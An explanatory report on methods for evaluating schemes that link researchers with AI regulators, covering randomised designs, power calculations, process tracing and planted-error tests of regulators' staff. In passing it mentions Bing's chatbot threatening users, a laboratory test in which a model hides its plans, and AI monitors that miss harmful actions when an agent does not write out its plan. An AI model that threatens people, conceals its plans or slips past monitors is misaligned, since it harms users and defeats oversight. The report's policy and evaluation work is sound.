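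The risk is realistic because the staff who run these schemes like to go back to people they know. A member of CAPE's delivery team said that when they had to move fast, they turned to academics they had already seen perform well with officials. Public comments on AI are similarly lopsided. Tran and colleagues found that 38 of 779 commenters accounted for 55% of the citations commenters made to their own organisation's work. The 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as companies. An official who saw only the number of sources would not know how many came from the commenters' own organisations.

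Researchers who work closely with officials can also lose their independence. Oliver and colleagues warn that officials may press researchers to frame findings in a particular way, stop them from publishing, or use their work to justify decisions already made. Several of Martin's interviewees said they had had to defend their organisation's independence, and one called it a fight with funders. This danger differs from regulatory capture, in which a government defers to a company, because here the researcher defers to the government.

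Repeat requests from a regulator are one of the better measures, but they are ambiguous because an official may return to a researcher whose advice was convenient rather than good. If a researcher told the AI Office that its favourite test was worthless, the office might stop calling her, and the scheme would record fewer repeat requests even if that was the most valuable advice it had provided.

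### Does demanding more evidence help?

Most of these measures assume that more use of research is better. People in AI policy disagree about this, because a call for more research can also be a way to avoid acting.

The dispute peaked in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI models. Several members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of such models causing mass casualties, and Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence. That year Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy." They and three others published another article on the subject in *Science* in 2025, which Bommasani cites in his later proposal for a consensus role for the NeurIPS conference.

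The case for a high standard is that a rule such as a ban on a type of model is expensive and hard to reverse. If officials act on a guess, they may suppress something useful or guard against the wrong danger. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against. Martin Casado, a technology investor, first wants to know how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

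Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers study easily measured harms more than subtle ones, and there is no data on disasters that have not happened yet. AI companies also employ or fund many of the researchers. Policymakers who wait for evidence will therefore tend to neglect whatever it leaves out.

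Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which spent decades demanding more research while they delayed regulation. The comparison shows that a demand for evidence can be a tactic, but not that any particular person is using it as one. They also say that five of the opposing article's 17 authors had company ties that it did not disclose. The article later gained a general note about unlisted affiliations. Such ties are a reason to read the argument more carefully, but they do not make it wrong.

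Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is the distinction between *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and *process* regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 process measures, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

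This resolves much of the dispute. Bommasani's group set their high standard for highly committal policies, and their critics acknowledge that the group also called for incident reporting, monitoring and a registry, though without saying what regulators should do about them. The AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents show what process rules can do. The Office could demand answers because EU law had given it that power before the incidents.

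The hard cases are rules that produce evidence but place a heavy burden on developers. An independent risk assessment before release counts as process regulation, but if it delayed a model by three months, it would feel like substantive regulation to the developer. Casper and colleagues say that process rules are generally far less burdensome than substantive ones, which is surely right for registration. For outside assessments, officials have to weigh the delay against what they would learn.

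*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a middle position by widening what counts as evidence beyond observed harms to include modelling, simulations, attempts to make systems fail, and the history of other technologies. On this view, a laboratory test in which a model hides its plans is evidence for a rule, even if no model has yet done so in public. A safety researcher can help a regulator with the technical question of how strong that evidence is.

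Tran and colleagues found that, for comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. They think this conflicts with the AI industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delay tactic. This interpretation goes further than their figures support, because they did not record what policies each comment supported and their business group was not limited to AI developers. A company may also know a great deal from its own operations without citing a paper.

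Anyone evaluating a link should record whether the regulator acted in time as well as how much research it used. A researcher might tell an official that the existing evidence justifies a reporting duty but not a ban. That advice could settle the matter in an hour without adding a citation. If the official instead put off the decision for a year and commissioned two studies, a count of research use would make the delay look like the better result.

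### When intermediate measures are good enough

People who run schemes can reasonably reply that changes in policy are rare and slow, so a scheme that had to wait for one would run out of money before it could show anything. CAPE's participants said its effects on policy would take time to appear, and described the skills and contacts they had gained as possible precursors.

Measures of contact, understanding and use give a funder some evidence while waiting for improved decisions, which may be rare. Suppose a matching service answers 40 requests a year and, on average, one request in 50 improves an important decision. In any given year, it has a 45% chance of improving none (0.98⁴⁰). A funder who looked only at decisions would close this valuable service after its first year almost half the time.

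The reply works best when the funder is looking for failure, which a low count can establish. Even if the count is high, every later premise could still be false, so the scheme may not have succeeded.

Measuring an intermediate step also works when that step is the goal. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of a funder that wants to broaden the debate about an issue and has no particular policy in mind. If a scheme aims only to teach AI Office staff how model evaluations work, a good test of what they learned measures the result directly.

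A scheme that promises better regulation needs evidence that the step it measures usually leads to the next one. Nobody has shown this for AI regulators. The closest evidence is a correlation between research language in American bills and the bills' progress, which may not be causal. The measure should also be hard to raise without doing useful work. A scheme can increase attendance at an event by serving lunch, so an official's written account of how she used an answer is a better measure on this count.

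The reply also gets weaker with time. After three years the same matching service would have answered 120 requests, and the chance that it had improved no important decision would have fallen to about 9%. By then its staff should be able to describe at least one such decision, in confidence if necessary, and explain why it would have gone differently without them.

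## Comparing participants with non-participants

A scheme's staff may be able to describe a decision they think they improved, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them. If the scheme serves many people or offices, an evaluator can estimate this by following similar ones that did not take part. AI safety schemes rarely publish such comparisons. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an evaluation specialist who was new to the field audited 17 programmes, including the Horizon fellowship. None published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants.

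Comparing fellows with everyone the scheme rejected would not be enough. Suppose 90% of fellows work in policy two years later, against 40% of rejected applicants. Part of the 50-point gap may come from the fellowship. The rest comes from the selection panel, which picked the applicants most likely to have such a career anyway. Four designs can separate the two:

| Design | What the evaluator randomises or compares | Main assumption | Possible use |
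|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Chance decides which qualified applicants get a place | Winners and losers differ only by luck, and the evaluator can trace both | A fellowship with 60 good applicants for 30 places |
| Waiting list | Chance decides who starts now and who starts later | The effect appears before the second group starts, and waiting itself changes nothing | A matching service that cannot take on every office at once |
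| Stepped wedge | Chance decides the order in which whole agencies join | The analysis separates the programme's effect from other changes over time | Secondees for national authorities, in three waves |
| Cut-off | Applicants just above the selection score against those just below it | The two groups are alike except for the place, and nobody adjusted scores to favour someone | A fellowship that ranks its applicants and keeps the scores |

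### Lotteries

A fellowship would first reject unsuitable applicants, as usual. If 60 people remained for 30 places, it would choose 30 at random. Random selection tends to make the people chosen and those not chosen similar in ability, ambition and political views, as well as in qualities not recorded on application forms. Two years later, the evaluator would find out what all 60 are doing.

In the invented fellowship, 54 of 60 fellows stayed in policy work. If the fellowship had drawn them from 120 qualified applicants, and 42 of the 60 who were not drawn had also gone into policy, the funder could compare a rate of 90% among fellows with 70% among the others. It could then credit the fellowship with adding about 12 people to policy work, instead of 54.

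The evaluator has to keep everyone in the group the draw assigned them to. If six winners never find a host, leaving them out would mean comparing the most employable winners with all the losers, which would overstate the fellowship's effect. In a scheme like Horizon's, where hosts make the offers, the draw would decide who enters the search for a host.

Panels that do not want to leave their best candidates to chance could admit the top 15 outright and fill the other 15 places by a draw among the next 30 applicants. The comparison would then include fewer people, and its result would apply only to those in the draw.

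### Brazilian mayors and tax letters

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, used random invitations to test whether research changed what governments did. They worked with a confederation of Brazilian municipalities at its 2016 convention for recently elected mayors. They invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors in the study to a 45-minute session and used the other 937 as a control group. At the session, a local instructor presented studies showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes, and gave each mayor a printed brief.

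Between 15 and 24 months later, the team phoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent such reminders. In the control group, 32% did. Attending the session raised the rate by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. Most evaluations of links never measure whether decisions changed, as this one did.

Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, and younger and college-educated mayors were more likely to, so comparing attenders with absentees would have been misleading. Hjort and colleagues instead compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference from roughly four points to about ten to estimate the effect on mayors who attended. This works only if the invitation had no effect on absentees. The team emailed absentees a link to the brief afterwards, but few opened it.

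The headline estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 5.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about zero to 21 points, and the result just misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Tax officials, whom the team interviewed separately, gave almost the same answer as the mayors, which supports the result. Officials in the invited municipalities also had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters work, so mayors had passed some of the information on to their staff.

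Hjort and colleagues chose a policy that was cheap, easy and not obviously controversial. They acknowledge that some mayors may simply have learned that reminder letters exist, and that a bare recommendation might have worked as well as the research. An order to restrict a frontier model is expensive and contested, so a single briefing would probably have less effect on the decision to issue one.

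No country has 1,800 AI regulators, but American state legislatures have enough members for a randomised study. Schiff and Schiff sent randomly assigned emails about AI to more than 7,300 legislative offices, though they measured only whether recipients engaged with them. A similar study could invite randomly chosen legislators to a session on reporting AI incidents, then check two years later whether their bills required such reporting.

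### Waiting lists and the Ontario trial

With a waiting list, every office that signs up for a matching service eventually gets it. Half might start in January and the rest in July, and the evaluator would compare the two groups in June. Making the second group wait six months for help is easier to defend than refusing it altogether.

A waiting list is a poor way to get a comparison group for year-long postings. Good researchers who have to wait a year will take other jobs. Once the second group starts, nobody is left to compare with the first, so the evaluator could never learn whether the posting affected participants' careers five years later.

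*Effects of an evidence service on health-system policy makers' use of research* (Lavis, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) describes a plan to invite about 168 policy analysts and advisers in one division of Ontario's health ministry to join a trial. Everyone who joined would be able to search a database of more than 1,400 research syntheses. For six months, a randomly chosen half would also get monthly email alerts and the full text of articles. The other half would then get the full service too.

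The main outcome was how often each person visited the site. Lavis and colleagues acknowledged that visits were a proxy for the use of research in policy, and that many steps separated visits from better health.

*A process evaluation accompanying an attempted randomized controlled trial* (Wilson, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2015) reports that the division had 138 eligible staff by the time recruitment began. Only 59 replied to three rounds of invitations, and 21 (15%) agreed to take part. The team cancelled the trial, so it did not show whether the full service works better than the basic one.

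Staff turnover explained many of the refusals. Of the 38 people who declined, 22 had moved to another division or ministry, and seven more were on short contracts, retiring or going on leave. The head of the division had supported the trial with a letter and an email, but evidently this did not persuade enough people to take part. One of nine staff interviewed later said it had helped when a manager called the trial a priority.

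Wilson and colleagues suggest randomising whole divisions next time, with the consent of each division's head. This fits how officials work, because several analysts usually contribute to one policy. However, they propose taking two divisions from each Canadian province, which would give only 20.

An evaluator studying AI regulators should expect the same problem. An enforcement unit might have a few dozen staff, many of them new and some about to leave for an AI developer. It would be safer to recruit the unit as a whole and measure what it produces, so that the evaluation doesn't depend on the same people being there at the end.

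### Staggered entry and the SPIRIT trial

In a *stepped-wedge* trial, all agencies start without the programme and receive it in random order until every agency has it. Evaluators can compare each agency with itself before it received the programme, and with agencies still waiting for it over the same period.

Letting agencies choose their own start dates would bias the comparison, because the keenest would go first. Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015) point out in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* that randomising removes the possibility of a systematically biased order. They also discuss investigators who decided, for ethical and logistical reasons, not to randomise hospital wards. According to *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine*, the agencies ideally would not know their start dates either, but in practice many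 need time to prepare.

SPIRIT, a trial in six health policy agencies in Sydney, is the best example of this design in policy work. Its team identified 16 eligible agencies and invited the six that ranked highest on staff numbers and focus on health. All six agreed, and *Policymakers’ experience of a capacity-building intervention* says each chief executive signed for the whole organisation. The Ontario team, by contrast, had tried to recruit staff one by one.

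Two agencies started in each of three six-month periods, and the team took measurements every six months for 30 months. The programme lasted about a year in each agency. It began by showing leaders how their staff had scored and asking them to set goals. Agencies then received training, talks by leading researchers, discussions with researchers on topics the agency chose, and a trial run of a service such as a rapid evidence review. An experienced broker helped each agency adapt the programme to its work.

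*Increasing the capacity of policy agencies to use research findings* gives the final results:

| Measure | Before | After | Estimated effect of SPIRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in using research (7 to 35) | 23.1 | 24.6 | +1.6 points (p = 0.03) |
| Interaction with researchers (6 to 24) | 12.4 | 12.6 | None (p = 0.92) |
| Staff reporting tactical use | 59% | 86% | Odds five times higher (p = 0.01) |
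| Staff reporting conceptual use | 74% | 87% | Unclear (p = 0.29) |
| Staff reporting instrumental use | 77% | 89% | None (p = 0.93) |
| Staff reporting imposed use | 24% | 45% | Unclear (p = 0.86) |

The most instructive row is the one on instrumental use, where a simple before-and-after study would have found a 12-point rise and credited the programme with it. After adjusting for the passage of time, the SPIRIT team estimated no effect, so the rise seems to have happened for other reasons. But the estimate is very uncertain, and the programme could have cut the odds of instrumental use by three-quarters or almost quadrupled them.

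Agency leaders also reported better systems for supporting research use, especially staff training. The team concludes that small, worthwhile gains are likely, noting that 18 of its 20 measures moved in the hoped-for direction. This is weaker support than it sounds, because many of the answers came from the same people. About one of the 20 measures would also be expected to be statistically significant by chance alone.

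The clearest change in behaviour was in tactical use, where officials use research to support positions they already hold. The team argues that this is justified because officials have to win over their superiors and the public. That is reasonable, but an AI regulator that only got better at defending its existing views would not have made better decisions.

All these results rely on self-reports from staff and leaders. Only 56% of eligible staff answered the survey, and one senior person in each agency described its systems. The team had developed a measure based on policy documents, but found that it could not show change soon enough because a document can take more than a year to write.

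A stepped wedge trial would suit the national authorities that enforce the AI Act's rules on most AI systems. If a scheme could lend researchers to nine countries' authorities a year, it could cover all 27 EU countries in three years and draw lots for the order. If a serious AI incident in the second year made every authority ask for more research, the authorities still waiting for researchers would show roughly how much of the increase the incident had caused. *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* stresses adjusting for such changes over time because the measurements without the scheme come, on average, from earlier dates than those with it.

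The comparison is harder when the programme's effect grows over time. Suppose a secondee improves an authority's work by five points in her first year and another five in her second. During that second year, a second authority receives its own secondee and also improves by five points. If the evaluator uses the first authority as a comparison and assumes the programme is no longer changing its work, the second secondee will seem to have achieved nothing.

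*Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (2021) recommends allowing for an effect that changes over time unless there is compelling evidence that it is immediate. Lee (2024), in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, adds that the evaluator must correctly choose whether to model the effect as depending on how long an agency has had the programme or on the calendar date. Confusing the two can make a helpful programme look harmful. Secondees take months to learn their hosts' work, so their effect would almost certainly change over time.

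### Comparing applicants near the cut-off

A scheme that does not select participants at random can still estimate its effect by comparing applicants who scored just above and just below its cut-off, which statisticians call a *regression discontinuity* design. Suppose a fellowship gives 300 applicants marks out of 100 and accepts the top 30, which puts the cut-off at 81. Someone with 82 is probably much like someone with 80, since a different marker could easily have reversed their scores. If people just above the cut-off do much better afterwards than those just below it, the fellowship is the likely reason.

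The comparison fails if the panel sees the list and raises a favourite's score from 79 to 82 to get them over the cutoff. It also fails if selection depends on more than the score. DSIT chooses its fellows largely through conversations with host teams, so to use this comparison it would first have to score those conversations and then select fellows by score.

A cut-off study needs no change to selection, so a scheme that has kept its scores could study past cohorts now. It also measures the effect on borderline applicants, the people a funder would add by paying for more places. But few applicants fall near the cut-off, and this design often needs around three times as many people as a lottery for the same precision.

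### How many people a lottery needs

Suppose a fellowship draws 30 winners and 30 losers, and the outcome is whether each person is working on AI for a public body two years later. In truth, the fellowship doubles the rate from 20% to 40%. The chance that the study will detect this follows in three steps:

1. Luck makes the measured gap vary around the true 20 points. Its standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/30 + 0.2 × 0.8/30) = 0.115, or 11.5 points.
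2. By the usual 5% standard, the measured gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which here is about 23 points.
3. The true gap is smaller than that, so the study will usually miss it. The chance of a significant result, known as the study's *power*, is about 41%.

Evaluators usually aim for at least 80%. Here that takes about 80 people in each group:

| Winners | Losers | Power |
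|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 41% |
| 30 | 120 | 54% |
| 60 | 60 | 69% |
| 80 | 80 | 81% |
| 90 | 90 | 85% |

Following more losers is cheap but has limited value. With 30 winners, the study would have only 61% power even if it followed an unlimited number of losers. Detecting a smaller effect would require far larger groups. If the fellowship raised the rate from 20% to 30%, the study would need about 290 people in each group.

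A small study is also misleading when its result is significant. With 30 people in each group, a measured gap must be about 23 points or more to be significant, so every significant positive result overstates the true gap of 20 points. A fellowship that published only such results would exaggerate its effect, even if all its figures were real.

Many cohorts are too small for a lottery of their own. Pivotal Research, which runs a nine-week AI research fellowship in London, says its summer 2026 cohort has about 25 fellows, and the first British policy fellowships funded by the Economic and Social Research Council also had 25 places. A scheme with 25 to 35 fellows should not let its reputation depend on a yes-or-no outcome from one cohort.

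A scheme that selects participants by random draw could pool several cohorts. Three cohorts of 30, each with as many losers as winners, would give 85% power, but results would take about five years with a two-year follow-up. Several schemes could get results sooner by running draws in the same year and agreeing on one definition of success. Because different schemes attract different applicants, the evaluator should compare winners with losers from the same draw and then average the results. This average can hide that one scheme works and another does not.

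A graded outcome gives more information than a yes-or-no one. All 60 people could review an invented company's safety report before the draw and a different one a year later, and experts could mark each review out of 100 by how many flaws the person found. If the marks had a standard deviation of 20, a study with 30 people in each group would have 80% power to detect a difference of about 14 points. Adjusting for the first mark could reduce this to about 10 points if the two marks had a correlation of 0.7.

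The marks would measure understanding but not decisions. To compare careers, the evaluator could count the months each person spent on government AI work over three years, which would distinguish someone who stayed throughout from someone who left after a few weeks.

When the scheme serves whole agencies, adding agencies to the evaluation improves precision much more than adding staff from the same agencies. Colleagues share managers and habits, so their answers tend to be similar. Suppose an evaluator surveys 25 people in each of six agencies, and a tenth of the variation in their answers comes from differences between agencies. The 150 answers then give only as much information as about 44 independent ones (150 ÷ 3.4). SPIRIT's wide margins of uncertainty are therefore unsurprising.

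### What can spoil the comparison

Applicants who lose Horizon's draw may find similar posts elsewhere, such as at TechCongress, and their later careers would then also reflect a fellowship. If nine of the 30 losers did this and gained as much as the winners, the losers' rate would rise from 20% to 26%. The gap would shrink to 14 points, and the study would need about 170 people in each group instead of 80.

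This is an error only if the funder wants to know what a year in government does for a researcher. The 14-point difference understates that effect, but it correctly measures what Horizon adds when other fellowships are available. The evaluator should record where unsuccessful applicants went, so that readers can tell which effect the figure measures.

Officials also share what they learn. In the congressional trial, members who wrote bills together could pick up research language from one another, and the Ontario team could not rule out that staff with the full service would forward their alerts to the control group. Legislators may do this deliberately. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes briefing roughly 75 state legislators, each on four bills chosen at random from a list of 16. According to the interview's summary,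 he found that lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues.

Participants who share what they learn with non-participants help policy but make the scheme look less effective than it is. Evaluators usually address this by randomising units that seldom talk to each other, such as whole legislatures or countries. They can also study the spread directly, as Hjort and colleagues did when they asked tax officials as well as the invited mayors how well reminder letters work.

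Officials may also guess what the evaluator hopes to hear, as staffers in the congressional trial may have done. The Brazilian team took three precautions. It asked about a specific practice rather than attitudes to research. It included a question on electronic procurement, which the session should not have affected, and found no effect there. It also asked whether the tax letters mentioned a constitutional reform of 1988, a mention so unlikely that a "yes" showed the person was not paying attention.

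An evaluator could run similar checks on an AI regulator's staff. If those who had worked with a monitoring expert also reported making better use of research on copyright, which nobody had discussed with them, the evaluator should suspect that they were just being polite.

Raters who know which offices took part can favour them without meaning to. *The stepped wedge trial design*, a review of such trials, identifies this as a particular concern when the outcome involves judgement, since agencies will nearly always know when their own programme has begun. The raters need not know, however. In Brazil, the nine interviewers did not know which mayors had been invited or what the study was meant to show. An assistant could remove dates and names from a regulator's information requests and shuffle the requests before experts scored them.

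### Is it fair to draw lots for expertise?

A fellowship with 60 good applicants and 30 places will disappoint 30 of them whether or not it uses a lottery. The most common objection to a lottery is that it wastes talent and treats people unfairly. A draw is unfair only if the panel can reliably tell which of the 60 would do the most good. Panels may believe they can, but they have no way of knowing if their scheme has never followed up the people it rejected.

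A control group can also receive some help. The congressional offices in the control group still received research material, and Ontario's control group would have kept access to the basic database. SPIRIT's team chose a stepped wedge partly so that every agency would get the programme. The drawback is that a funder must commit to serving every agency before knowing whether the programme works.

A more serious objection is that randomising could be unsafe. Suppose the AI Office has a week to decide whether a developer's monitor is adequate, and is denied the one available expert by a coin toss. If the Office then accepts a bad safeguard, the public, which never agreed to the study, bears the risk. Randomising questions within one regulator would raise this problem most often.

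The objection is right in four situations:

- The question is urgent, and a mistake could cause serious harm.
- The scheme has enough experts for everyone, so a control group would go without only for the sake of the study.
- One candidate is plainly the best fit, for example because only three people understand a kind of monitor and two have ties to its developer.
- Good evidence already shows that the help works.

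The last of these does not yet apply to any scheme linking researchers with AI regulators. The first will apply to some requests in almost every scheme, so the evaluator should agree on an exemption in advance. A control-group office that receives an urgent file would then get an expert at once, but the evaluator would still count it as a control. This makes the scheme's measured effect a little smaller, but that is better than withholding help in an emergency. If most of a regulator's requests would qualify for the exemption, the scheme should not randomise any of them.

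## Evaluating a link when there is only one regulator

A fellowship can choose among its applicants by lottery, but the EU has only one AI Office, so there is no second office to compare it with. Its unit for evaluating frontier models had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit of that size may make only a few important decisions a year, mostly on confidential files. According to Mondaq, the Commission did not even name the companies that received its first safety requests.

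An evaluator can still learn a lot from a single regulator. She can investigate one decision closely enough to judge whether a link changed it. She can also test how well the regulator's staff judge technical evidence with and without a researcher's help.

### Process tracing

Political scientists have long used *process tracing* to explain single events. The evaluator lists the possible explanations of a decision, works out what evidence each would have left, and looks for evidence that only one would have left.

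*Process Tracing Method in Program Evaluation*, from the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, distinguishes two kinds of evidence. "Need to find" evidence should exist if an explanation is true, so its absence counts against the explanation. "Love to find" evidence is hard to explain any other way, so finding it strongly supports the explanation, but its absence proves little. To test whether a researcher changed a rule, an evaluator needs to find that she was in contact with the drafters before the change. The evaluator would love to find the researcher's unusual wording in the next draft.

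Suppose the AI Office changes its guidance so that developers must report how often their monitors miss harmful actions when an agent does not write out its plan. A researcher on secondment had recommended this in a memo. The evaluator might list four explanations:

| Explanation | What she should find if it is true |
|---|---|
| The researcher caused the change | No such requirement in drafts from before the memo, and the memo's wording in the next draft |
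| The Office had already planned it | The requirement in a draft or work plan from before the researcher arrived |
| An incident forced the change | Emails about the incident just before the change, and other rules tightened in the same week |
| Somebody else supplied the idea | An earlier paper or consultation response with wording closer to the guidance |

She should write this table before she opens the files, because otherwise she could read almost any document as support for the researcher. She should also allow for causes that worked together. For example, an incident in July may have made officials willing to take advice they had ignored in April, in which case neither would have been enough alone.

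The World Bank's evaluators used the method to find out whether one of the Bank's reports had influenced a country's policy reforms. They could not interview the national officials. A think tank that had worked with the Bank answered their questions with a short, mostly vague statement. Bank staff remembered monthly meetings with the think tank but, after several years, could not recall the details.

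The evaluators compared dated documents. The think tank's early papers lacked many of the ideas in the Bank's early drafts, and those ideas later appeared in the think tank's report to the government. The evaluators also found a speech in which the head of state cited the Bank and described some of the problems it had identified. They started out sceptical but concluded that the Bank's work "very probably" had an influence. They work for the World Bank, which is a reason for some caution, but an outsider with the same drafts could check most of their reasoning.

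An AI regulator could make this kind of study much easier by keeping every dated draft from the start. An evaluator with access to the drafts of the AI Office's information requests, for example, could see which questions the EU's Scientific Panel added.

### An example in numbers

Process tracing is based on Bayesian reasoning, in which each new piece of evidence raises or lowers the probability of an explanation. The evaluator might start with a probability of 0.3, called the *prior*, that the researcher caused the change in the guidance. That figure could come from the scheme's record, if about three in ten of its earlier claims had held up when checked.

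She then finds a draft, dated two days after the memo, that contains the new requirement in the researcher's words. She estimates a probability of 0.6 that such a draft would exist and turn up if the researcher caused the change, and 0.1 if she did not. The new probability is:

(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.25 = 0.72

In 100 cases like this one, the researcher would have caused the change in 30, and the draft would turn up in 18 of those. It would also turn up in seven of the 70 cases where she did not cause the change. Finding the draft therefore raises the probability that she caused the change from 30% to 72% (18 of 25). If the evaluator searches and finds no such draft, the probability falls to 16%.

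The result depends heavily on the estimates:

| Prior | Probability if the draft had a 0.1 chance of turning up anyway | Probability if it had a 0.3 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

The chance that the same draft would have appeared without the link deserves the most scrutiny. If the researcher had taken her wording from a well-known paper, the drafters could have found it there too. A chance of 0.3 would then be more realistic than 0.1, and the draft would not settle whether the link made a difference.

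Evidence from people who have talked to each other is easy to count twice. Suppose two officials both say that the researcher changed their minds, and each statement is twice as likely if she did as if she didn't. One statement raises the probability that she did from 0.72 to 0.84, and two independent statements would raise it to 0.91. But if the officials agreed on their story beforehand, the second statement adds almost nothing. On the World Bank's scale for putting probabilities into words, 80% is "very probably" and anything above 90% is "almost certainly", so treating the statements as independent would give the scheme a better verdict than the evidence supports.

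Methodologists disagree about whether such calculations are worth doing. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group advises evaluators to leave the numbers out of final reports unless they can meaningfully quantify the likelihoods. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Charman, Fairfield and Bennett, 2021) is much more positive about explicit Bayesian methods. *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2017) uses them to evaluate a campaign for universal health care in Ghana, and argues that explicit criteria for evidence reduce confirmation bias.

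For an AI regulator, the numbers are probably most useful as a working tool for finding which missing document would most change the evaluator's mind. Two or three people should set the numbers independently before anyone sees the files. The final report can then give the verdict in words, next to the evidence.

### Contribution analysis

A decision usually has several causes, and the late John Mayne developed *contribution analysis* to judge whether a programme was one of them. Mayne (2008), in *Contribution analysis*, recommended it for cases where an experiment is not practical. Nielsen and Lemire (2026), in *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis*, give his steps:

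1. Set out the question about cause and effect.
2. Develop a theory of change, which says how the programme should produce its result and what else has to be true.
3. Gather the existing evidence on each part of the theory.
4. Write down the claim that the programme contributed, with the challenges to it.
5. Look for more evidence where the claim is weak.
6. Revise the claim, and go back to step 4 if necessary.

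The results chain from contact to a better outcome can serve as a link's theory of change. In the guidance example, an evaluator might conclude that an incident made officials want a stricter rule, a lawyer found a legal basis for one, and the researcher told them what to ask for. Without her, the Office would have asked developers for "details of monitoring", so her contribution is the difference between that vague request and the one it made.

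TASO's *Contribution analysis*, a guide for evaluators in higher education, lists conditions for claiming that a programme contributed to a result. The programme must have carried out its activities, evidence must support the expected chain of results, and the evaluator must have assessed the other influences. Schemes' success stories fail the last condition most often.

The method's flexibility is also its main weakness. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group explains that evaluators keep refining the theory as evidence comes in, instead of testing a fixed hypothesis. A careless evaluator will end up with an account that fits the evidence only because she adjusted it to fit. Befani and Mayne, in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, therefore use contribution analysis to build the overall account and process tracing to test its links.

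Both methods take a lot of time. Nielsen and Lemire quote two experienced evaluators who could not promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions. If a regulator makes twenty technical decisions a year, the evaluator might trace four. She should choose them by a rule fixed in advance, such as picking two at random from the decisions the scheme claims to have influenced and two from the rest.

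Neither method can estimate the size of an effect. Befani and Mayne describe their aim as "increasing our confidence" that a programme had an impact, not measuring the impact. Showing that a researcher changed a decision also doesn't prove that she improved it.

### Testing the regulator's judgement

An evaluator can learn more about the quality of the regulator's decisions by testing its staff. Medical researchers have used several suitable tests. Using them on an AI regulator is a proposal, and each would need a small trial first.

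One option is to plant errors in a file and count how many the staff find. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study in which a journal tested 607 of its reviewers with three papers containing nine deliberately added major errors. The reviewers found 2.6 of them on average. *Keep calm and carry on* gives the study's averages as 2.58 to 3.0. Specialists missed about two-thirds of the major errors in their own field, so a low score for a regulator's staff would not be shocking.

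The AI version could be a 40-page safety report from an invented developer. The evaluator might plant nine serious flaws in it. For example, the developer tested its monitor only on agents that wrote out their plans, and left failed runs out of the average. She would also include some sound passages that look suspicious.

Each official would read one file alone and another with a researcher's help. A random draw would decide which file came with help and which came first, so that a difference in difficulty could not favour either condition. A small office could take part because every official would provide a result both with and without help.

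Suppose officials working alone find three flaws and raise one false alarm, but with a researcher's help they find six flaws and raise four false alarms. The researcher has helped them catch twice as many flaws but has also made them suspicious of sound work, which would waste their time and the developer's. The evaluator should therefore score false alarms and the final decision as well as the flaws found.

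Testing the researcher alone is also useful. If she finds seven flaws by herself but officials act on only four after talking to her, better communication would help the office more than another expert would.

Studies of peer review suggest that some kinds of help work better than others. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training, including workshops, mentoring and feedback, did not improve their reports, though the results varied so much that a benefit remains possible. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 novices using an online tool based on a reporting checklist correctly judged 6.39 of nine aspects of a paper on average, compared with 5.03 for the usual review process. A regulator should therefore test separately how much a researcher helps by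 teaching its staff, by writing them a checklist and by reading the file with them.

Planted-error tests take place during exercises, when people pay more attention than usual. Auditors sometimes test a regulator without warning. *Nuclear Security*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the office covertly tested the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing requirements and found them effective in two of three cases. A covert test of an AI regulator would be more realistic than an exercise, but it could take staff away from a real danger, so an announced exercise is the better place to start.

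Another option is to randomise each technical question as it comes in. McGowan, Hogg and colleagues (2008) did this in *Just-in-Time Information Improved Decision-Making in Primary Care*, which studied a service where librarians answered doctors' clinical questions during working hours. They randomised 1,889 questions from only 88 participants. Each doctor could have questions in both groups, so differences between doctors mattered much less.

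An AI regulator could send half of its non-urgent questions to the linked researcher and have officials answer the rest as usual. Outside experts would later mark all the answers without knowing who wrote them. With only sixty such questions a year, a regulator could detect only a large difference in quality. Officials might also learn from the researcher's answers, which would narrow the difference.

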